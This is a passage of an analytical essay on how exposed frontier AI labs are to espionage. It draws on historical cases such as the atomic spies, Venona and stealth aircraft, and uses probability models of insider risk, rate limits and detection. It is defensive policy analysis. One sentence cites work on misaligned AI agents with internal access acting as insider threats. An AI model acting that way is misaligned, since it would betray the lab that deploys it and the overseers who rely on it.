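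Money is therefore probably a stronger motive for spying at AI labs than it was at Los Alamos. But Los Alamos is an unusual benchmark, since later spies in government often worked for money.

### Are today's attackers as strong?

China lacks the supply of willing Communists that Moscow had, so it may have to pay, pressure or deceive people, but its hackers do not need a willing insider. The FBI has described China's hacking program as larger than those of all other major nations combined. Arnold notes that a former FBI director said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours, or about 730 a year across all industries.

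Hacking can also help a foreign service find human sources. In an intrusion that American officials attribute to China, hackers took the US government personnel agency's records on about 22 million people, mostly from background investigations. A spy service can use such files to judge who might be open to pressure, just as vetters do. Soviet intelligence had nothing comparable in the 1940s.

There is less evidence about how much priority China gives to stealing from the labs. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese leaders did not yet take advanced AI seriously enough to mount their most extreme operations. Their interest has clearly grown since then. The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes Chinese companies extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders,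 Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reported that hackers aligned with China had posed as an Anthropic employee and as a former White House employee to get the passwords of AI policy experts.

Neither example is a top-priority state operation against a lab's weights. Companies carried out the distillation, and policy experts do not normally have access to weights. The SL5 draft describes a hypothetical attack with a billion-dollar budget, but no public evidence shows one against an AI lab.

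But a state may be able to steal a secret without making the theft its top priority. Soviet spies got the plutonium design even though Soviet leaders gave the bomb their full attention only after Hiroshima and made limited use of much of the intelligence they received during the war. Today's attackers are almost certainly better at stealing files than anyone was in 1945, but it is much less certain that they are better at recruiting scientists.

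### Venona and the detection problem

American investigators learned about several of the atomic spies through Venona, a secret Army project begun in February 1943 to decode Soviet cables. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers, then added random numbers from a "one-time pad", a set of sheets that sender and receiver were supposed to use once and destroy. A message encrypted this way is unbreakable if nobody reuses a sheet.

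In 1942 the Soviet office that printed the pads duplicated thousands of pages. Two messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ therefore sometimes went out with the same random numbers *k*. A codebreaker who found such a pair could subtract one coded message from the other:

(*m*₁ + *k*) − (*m*₂ + *k*) = *m*₁ − *m*₂

The random numbers cancel, which leaves only the difference between two messages. Codebreakers could then guess a likely phrase in one and check whether it produced sensible text in the other. They also had to reconstruct the Soviet codebook, so the work took years. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner decoded part of a 1944 cable that listed scientists working on the bomb. When the project ended in 1980, codebreakers had read about 3,000 messages, many only in part.

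Venona led investigators to Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Fuchs's confession then helped them find his courier, Harry Gold, who led them to David Greenglass. The FBI learned about George Koval and Oscar Seborer later and by other means.

| Spy | Started spying on the project | Investigators identified him | Public learned of him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | By 1942 | 1949 | 1950 |
| Hall | 1944 | 1950 | 1995–96 |
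| Greenglass | 1944 | 1950 | 1950 |
| Koval | About 1944 | Mid-1950s | 2007 |
| Seborer | About 1944 | Mid-1950s | 2019 |

Even the quickest of these identifications took more than five years. If a spy had started at an AI lab when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and had gone undetected as long as Greenglass, nobody would identify him until mid-2028. Labs have computer logs, which the Army lacked, and Google caught Ding sooner, but logs would not show what a researcher had memorized.

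AI labs have no equivalent of Venona. The NSA might have one, but it could have good reasons to keep quiet, as officials did about Hall. In December 2026 the NSA confirmed that foreign services were targeting the labs, Lotz reported, but it did not say publicly whether any had succeeded.

Intelligence agencies can miss thefts of their own files too. In 2016 a CIA programmer copied a collection of the agency's hacking tools. The CIA discovered the loss only when WikiLeaks began publishing material from the collection in March 2017. An internal review estimated that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a range that includes the likely size of a frontier model's weights. According to the review, the agency might still not have known if a foreign state had received the files and kept them secret.

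Companies can also keep a known breach quiet. According to Toner, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. The public learned of this only in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it.

A short list of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that few have happened. To see how weak, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a particular lab's weights. If the public would hear about 90% of such thefts by now, the absence of any report should lower that estimate to about 9%. If the public would hear about only 20% of them, it should fall only to 44%:

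(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

The estimate still falls in both cases. Silence can never be evidence that a theft took place, so a writer who is "almost certain" that China has infiltrated every lab needs direct evidence. Harris and Harris offer some. Insiders told them that state hackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. This would be extremely important if true, but the insiders are unnamed and no public evidence confirms their claim. One researcher also described a joke at his lab that it was China's leading AI lab because China was probably spying on everything it did, but the joke shows only that staff were worried.

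### How the number of people with access matters

An institution becomes more likely to have a spy as it gives more people access to a secret. If each person independently has a probability *p* of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy among *n* people is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The rates below are invented. Moving to the right in the table represents better vetting.

| People with access | 1 in 2,000 is a spy | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
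|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.25% |
| 500 | 22% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 71% | 22% |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 92% |

A rate of 1 in 2,000 is not obviously too high. Los Alamos had four known spies among roughly 3,000 people, or about 1 in 750, although conditions there were unusually good for Soviet recruiters.

Suppose a lab improves its vetting enough to halve the rate of spies among its staff, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. With 500 people, that nearly halves the chance of having at least one spy. With 5,000 people it cuts the chance by less than a quarter, and with 50,000 it makes almost no difference. The better vetting still halves the expected number of spies in every case, from 25 to 12.5 in the largest group, but one good spy may be enough to steal a lab's secrets.

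Cutting the number of people with access by a given factor has almost the same effect as improving vetting by that factor, and it may be much easier. Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough. If a lab restricts those details from 5,000 people to 50, the chance that at least one of them is a spy falls from 92% to 2.5%. Better background checks are unlikely to make each person a hundred times as trustworthy. Labs also give AI agents access to internal systems, which creates an insider risk with no counterpart in the weapons record. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) discusses this risk for government agencies.

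The Manhattan Project had spies, so an AI lab cannot be more likely than it was to have at least one. The atomic precedent can therefore understate the labs' exposure only if labs have more spies, lose secrets sooner or lose a wider range of them. More spies would usually mean faster losses. If each spy took five years on average to obtain and pass on a secret, and was equally likely to succeed at any time, the first of five would succeed after about one year on average. Los Alamos lost the plutonium design about two years after it opened, so a lab could not lose its secrets much sooner. It could more easily lose a wider range of secrets, particularly if one employee can read most of its code.

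The formula also assumes that people become spies independently of each other, which is doubtful. Greenglass's brother-in-law recruited him, and all five atomic spies had ties to the same political movement. A spy can recommend friends for jobs, and one flaw in a vetting process can let in several spies.

Clustering can greatly change the answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a foreign service seriously tries to place spies in a lab, that 1 in 200 staff are spies if it does, and that none are otherwise. The average rate is still 1 in 2,000, but the chance of at least one spy falls from 92% to 10% among 5,000 people and from 22% to 9% among 500. Restricting access from 5,000 people to 500 then hardly changes the chance that a spy is present, although it greatly reduces the number of spies if there are any. If the larger group has any, it probably has about 25.

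The truth probably lies between these two models. Hall and Fuchs each volunteered without knowing about the other, so their decisions were close to independent. The NSA's warning is also a reason to put the chance of a serious effort against the leading labs well above one in ten.

### Would one government project be safer?

Some people who accept the argument want the US government to run a single AI project, as it did for the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner is the best-known supporter of a government project on security grounds. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a private crash program on security, China could probably steal the weights of a highly advanced model if it made this its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could cut the chance below 10%. Aschenbrenner admitted that the government's record was imperfect, but said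 that only the government had the legal powers and the experience with state attackers.

Arnold is more cautious and thinks a full Manhattan-style program may not be necessary. He proposes three tiers. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to be open about safety tests, but the state would enforce secrecy around weights and new methods. Only the most dangerous models would get "military-grade" treatment, with cleared staff, audited data centres, and both the models and the methods behind them classified as state secrets.

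A national project would inherit many of the labs' problems. Harris and Harris found that American data centres rely on Chinese-made components that an attacker could use for spying or sabotage, and that moving production home would take years. They want a new data centre with security built in from the start. Staffing would be just as hard. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that a standard government background check can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University, told the magazine that top engineers would sooner join a start-up than move to rural North Dakota. A government in a hurry might do as Groves did and clear people it had doubts about.

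Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, gave the magazine a partial answer. He said most work at a lab does not require reading the full weights of a frontier model, so the harshest SL5 rules would apply only to small groups. His argument is persuasive for weights but less so for algorithmic secrets.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the security of a single project with that of several. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably the best protection the government can offer. But it would also be a more tempting target, and rivals might attack it earlier and harder, before its defences were ready. It could also grow larger than the labs it replaced, with more people and buildings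 to protect. Forethought concludes that weights would be harder to steal from one project but that rivals would try harder, and that the net effect is unclear.

The insider formula shows how much size could matter. If three labs each give 500 people access to important secrets, and 1 in 2,000 such people is a spy, the chance of at least one spy among the 1,500 is about 53%. If a single project replaced the labs and gave 5,000 people access, the chance would be 92%. To get back to 53%, the project's vetting would have to reduce the rate of spies to less than a third of what it was. Government files and investigators may make that possible, but it would use up much of the advantage that people expect from a government project.

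This calculation leaves out an argument for merging. Three labs with similar technology give a thief three chances, and the thief can choose the weakest. A single project removes that choice, but it also puts everything in one place, as Los Alamos did with the bomb design and the CIA did with its hacking tools.

The government could get some of the benefits without a merger. Forethought suggests that the government could provide strong security to several labs or require it of them, and that research might make such security cheaper. Researchers could then stay with their employers while the state protected the relatively few people and machines that handle the weights. Forethought tentatively opposes a single project, more out of concern about power than theft, because whoever controlled the West's only advanced AI project would have no domestic rival able to expose or check abuses.

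## The argument that weapons precedents overstate AI labs' exposure

AI labs may be less exposed to espionage than the cases of the atomic spies, A. Q. Khan and Su Bin suggest. Taken alone, those cases suggest that a determined state gets any secret it wants within a few years. But the weapons record probably looks worse than it was, because people mostly study its failures. Labs also have some advantages that weapons programs lacked. Their most valuable secret is a huge file that goes out of date quickly, rivals have other ways to catch up, and computers record who copies what. Most of these advantages protect model weights much better than algorithmic secrets.

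### How the famous cases became famous

Suppose a country ran 20 secret weapons programs and spies took the core secrets of five. If historians wrote only about those five, their readers would see a loss rate of 100% when the true rate was 25%. Nobody knows the true rate for real programs, because nobody has a full list of the programs and their losses.

Some large programs did keep their main secrets for a long time. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed biological weapons in breach of a treaty it had just signed. The network employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the program's scale only in 1989, when the director of one institute defected to Britain.

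Selection bias matters less for the atomic bomb than for the other well-known cases. Historians would have studied the bomb even if no one had spied on it, whereas few people would have heard of FDO if Khan had never worked there. Many forgotten programs may have kept their secrets because no foreign service tried hard to get them. If leading AI labs are now among China's top espionage targets, the loss rate for secret programs in general would understate the labs' risk.

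A record of success can also turn out to be wrong. The Manhattan Project's own security officers thought that they had kept its secrets.

### Early stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft are a closer comparison than Biopreparat, because private American companies built them while Soviet spies were trying to learn how. These aircraft reflect very little radar. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the program in 1974 and wanted to cut the distance at which Soviet radar could detect a plane by a factor of ten. Detection distance *R* depends on the fourth root of the radar cross-section *σ*, a measure of how large the plane looks to radar:

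*R* ∝ *σ*^(1/4)

The engineers therefore had to make *σ* 10,000 times smaller. Lockheed did this with the F-117 attack aircraft, and Northrop later did it with the B-2 bomber.

The Pentagon first gave its stealth program the lowest level of classification, then moved it to the highest in 1976 (Peter Westwick, *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, 2021). Some of the program's secrets lasted much longer than others.

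| Secret | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| That the United States was working on stealth | About a year; the Soviet Union had read about it in the American trade press by 1975 |
| That the F-117 existed | Officially until November 1988, seven years after its first flight |
| What the F-117 looked like | Also until November 1988, at least for the public |
| How to build one | No public evidence that the Soviet Union learned enough to copy it |

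When the Pentagon announced the F-117, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It's Been Flying 5 Years*, called it a "poorly kept secret". Two of the planes had already crashed. But the plane's details were better protected. A popular 1985 plastic model had smooth curves, while the real plane had flat panels. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The F-117 and the Future of Stealth*, pilots flew it only at night for eight years, and the first official photograph was deliberately made to distort its size and shape.

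Secrecy was only part of the reason the Soviet Union did not copy the plane. A Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had openly published a key piece of the theory, and American engineers read it in translation. Soviet designers had the idea first but apparently lacked the computers and factory skills to use it. Westwick cites a Lockheed designer's view that the Soviet Union could not have built an earlier spy plane, the SR-71, even from the blueprints, because it couldn't work titanium well enough. Stolen AI training methods are likewise little use without skilled people and computers.

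Insiders did try to sell stealth secrets. Thomas Cavanagh, a Northrop engineer in debt, offered documents to the Soviet Union in 1984, but the men he met were FBI agents. Noshir Gowadia, who had helped design the B-2's exhaust system, later helped China with a stealthy exhaust nozzle for a cruise missile, and in 2011 a judge sentenced him to 32 years in prison. Hundreds of documents, tapes and photographs were also missing from Lockheed's files in 1986. The Soviet Union may have learned more than anyone has made public.

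Westwick estimates that security added perhaps 15% to the cost of the B-2. The program cost about $45 billion, so security probably accounted for around $6 billion. New employees drew pay for weeks or months while they waited for clearance, and secrecy rules kept designers from talking freely with factory workers. The government was the only customer and paid for all this. Stealth is good evidence that a private company can protect technical details for years under those conditions, but much weaker evidence that a lab could do the same if it had to pay for its own security and vet its own staff.

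### A large file and a few sentences

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the size of model weights makes them defensible. He assumes a model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, which would fill a few terabytes. Writing them out by hand at one per second would take about 32,000 years. (Brundage says hundreds of thousands, which would be right for a model ten times as large.) Computers copy much faster, but engineers can limit the speed of the connection.

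Brundage also points out that almost nobody, even inside a lab, needs direct access to the file containing a model's weights. Klaus Fuchs could not have worked on implosion without learning how it worked, but an AI researcher can send questions to a model, and even adjust its behaviour, through software that never lets her copy the weights.

A lab has these advantages only if it builds the right systems. AI Frontiers notes that copying the weights would be trivial for someone with an unrestricted connection. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had started to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, but called these controls preliminary.

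A speed limit must also leave room for the lab's normal work. Thiergart and colleagues say their limit assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that must leave the protected area. That may be true of a research model, but probably not of a popular product. If 500 million people each received 10 kilobytes of text a day, or around 1,700 words, the lab would send out five terabytes daily. A thief could in principle hide a two-terabyte file in that traffic. They also warn in the same draft that current AI chips cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to get data out.

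Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that after decades of testing, cryptographers know that someone can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it, but that nobody has the same assurance about the weights of a model that answers questions over the internet.

The size argument barely applies to algorithmic secrets. Brundage concedes that an engineer can remember one and pass it on in "a sentence or two". Some methods take much longer to explain, and a thief who wants working code or chip designs has to copy files, as Linwei Ding did. But a competent rival may need only the main idea, since its own engineers can work out the rest.

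### Secrets that go out of date

Frontier labs replace their models every few months, so a thief has less time to steal something useful. A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Los Alamos lost the plutonium bomb design about two years after it opened. Suppose that a determined state is equally likely to get a secret at any time and takes two years on average. The chance that it succeeds within *T* years is then:

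1 − e^(−*T*/2)

| How long the secret stays valuable | Chance of theft in that time |
|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 9% |
| 6 months | 22% |
| 2 years | 63% |
| 10 years | 99% |

A lab with security no better than Los Alamos's would have a 78% chance of protecting a given model for the six months that mattered. The two-year average behind this estimate rests on one case, which is very weak evidence, but the direction of the effect is clear.

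However, the lab soon has a new model to protect. If it releases four in two years, each valuable for six months, the chance of losing at least one is again 63%. The actual risk over several models depends on whether the thief has to start again for each one. Hackers stayed in Boeing's network for about three years, long enough to see around 15 releases at OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 pace.

Continuing access is especially useful for stealing methods. If a rival is normally seven months behind and needs one month to use what it steals, a single stolen model puts it six months ahead of its own schedule, but the benefit fades as the leading lab advances. A spy who sends every new method as soon as the lab discovers it could keep the rival only one month behind for as long as he stays.

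Some stolen models would also stay useful after newer ones came out. If a model can find flaws in software, whoever stole it could still use it to attack any system whose owner has not fixed those flaws.

A single theft might be worthwhile if the stolen model could do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to develop the next model. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues noted that OpenAI expected automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive had suggested AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. The thief might never take the lead, because the original lab would still have the model and probably more computers to run it on. But the thief would no longer have to steal every new model to keep up.

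### Other ways to catch up

A rival has less reason to steal what it can learn in other ways. The American engineers who used Ufimtsev's theory did not need a spy in Moscow, because they could read his published work.

Hiring is another route. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI employees to get trade secrets. Federal judge Rita Lin has dismissed the case more than once. She considered it routine for an employer to ask candidates about past projects, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

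A rival can also distil a lab's models by training its own model on their outputs. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes this as an attack on the model, but opening customer accounts to collect those outputs is much cheaper and safer than recruiting a spy.

These methods do not fully replace theft. Brundage notes that even if DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly on outputs from OpenAI's o1, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. He expects some attackers will want the actual weights. Similarly, the Soviet Union read about the stealth program in trade magazines and still spied on the companies involved.

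A rival that can catch up in other ways has less reason to steal a lab's weights. It will make fewer attempts, which lowers the lab's exposure, but theft is no harder. The lab can't rely on this for long, because foreign leaders can change their priorities in a week, while secure buildings and chips take years to design. The lab's own precautions, such as blocking distillation or keeping its best model off the market, could also give a rival more reason to steal the weights.

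Hiring is another way for a lab to lose algorithmic secrets. A researcher who lawfully joins a competitor and helps it rediscover a method has not stolen anything, but the first lab still loses its advantage.

### How quickly a lab catches a thief

Investigators took about seven years to identify Fuchs, but labs can sometimes identify a suspect much faster. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) describes xAI's complaint against Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. According to xAI, Li copied secret files on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. The company found the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of its security logs.

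That was only 17 days after the alleged theft, but Li had already left with the files. He also allegedly changed the password that day on an account that held some of them, which made it harder for xAI to check what he had. OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room even faster, but possibly also too late.

Google became suspicious of Ding only about a year and a half after he began copying files. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he was still able to download the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

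These cases cannot show how long a typical thief goes undetected, because they include only thieves who were caught. Taylor and Snow (2010) acknowledge this problem in their study of American spies, where "undetected traitors are not included". If a lab used its logs to catch five of ten thieves within a month and never detected the other five, its known cases would suggest that it catches every thief within a month.

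The same problem affects longer records. Of the known American spies who began between 1947 and 1979, 37% spied for five years or more, compared with 18% of those who began between 1990 and 2015. Better detection may explain some of the difference. But the later group leaves out anyone investigators had not caught by 2015, and spies with long careers are especially likely to be missing.

Fast detection is most valuable when the theft is slow. If a lab limits the connection to one megabit per second and notices a theft after 17 days, the thief will have copied less than a tenth of a two-terabyte weights file, which is probably of little use. At one gigabit per second, the thief would have finished on the first day. Logs and speed limits therefore protect weights much better together than either does alone, but neither does much to protect a method that a researcher has memorized.

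### Brundage's case for protecting weights

Brundage uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks labs cannot protect AI systems from top state attackers, or could do so only by slowing research too much. He agrees with such people that attackers need to succeed only once, that AI systems depend on hardware and code from many suppliers, and that employees may be spies or face pressure from a foreign state. But he disagrees that labs should therefore give up on protecting weights.

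He gives two examples of security that works. Nobody is known to have stolen a nuclear weapon and used it, although armed forces have to keep these weapons ready for use. The companies that vouch for the identity of websites protect secret keys that billions of people rely on.

The nuclear example fits his distinction between weights and ideas, since the United States lost bomb designs to spies but is not known to have lost a bomb to one. However, a lab might not notice that someone had copied its weights, whereas guards would notice a missing bomb. Companies also sometimes fail to protect secret keys. The Chinese hackers who read US officials' e-mail in 2023 used a stolen Microsoft signing key, and a government review board found that Microsoft did not know how they had got it. Still, a key is a tiny file, and if companies can usually protect one, they may be able to protect a file of several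 terabytes more easily.

In Brundage's version of success, stealing a model would cost much more than building an equivalent one. Several people would have to approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre, and equipment at both ends of each cable would let through only certain kinds of data, in limited amounts. Armed guards would protect the building, and nobody would approach the chips without others watching.

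That standard gets harder to meet as models become more expensive. Defences that force a thief to spend $500 million are enough to protect a model that costs $100 million to build, but not one that costs $5 billion. Brundage also counts on US export controls to limit China's supply of advanced chips. But a company that cannot get enough chips to train a model has more reason to steal one, although it would still need chips to run it.

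He acknowledges that restricting access to weights makes it harder for some people to contribute, and that compartmentation means fewer people look at each problem. Staff complain about using company phones, let alone leaving their electronics outside the office. Requiring a government clearance for everyone would not work, because too many important researchers are not US citizens. When he wrote, no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. He thought a company could not accept measures that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor.

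Brundage therefore wants governments, companies and charities to share the cost of better tools. His priorities are chips that keep weights encrypted while a model runs, and free, well-tested software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it. He would apply the strictest rules to only a few models.

He would not try to protect most algorithmic secrets, because he expects the cost to be too high. He argues that these secrets matter only to someone with the computers to use them, and that the weights of the most capable models matter more in the end. Whether this is wise depends on how many computers the rival has. Suppose an American lab has five times as many computers as a Chinese one and methods that make each computer three times as productive. Its advantage in training is 15 to 1. If the Chinese lab steals the methods, the advantage falls to 5 to 1, which is still large.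 But if both labs had the same number of computers, the theft would wipe out the American lab's advantage in training, and protecting its weights would keep it ahead only until its rival trained a similar model.
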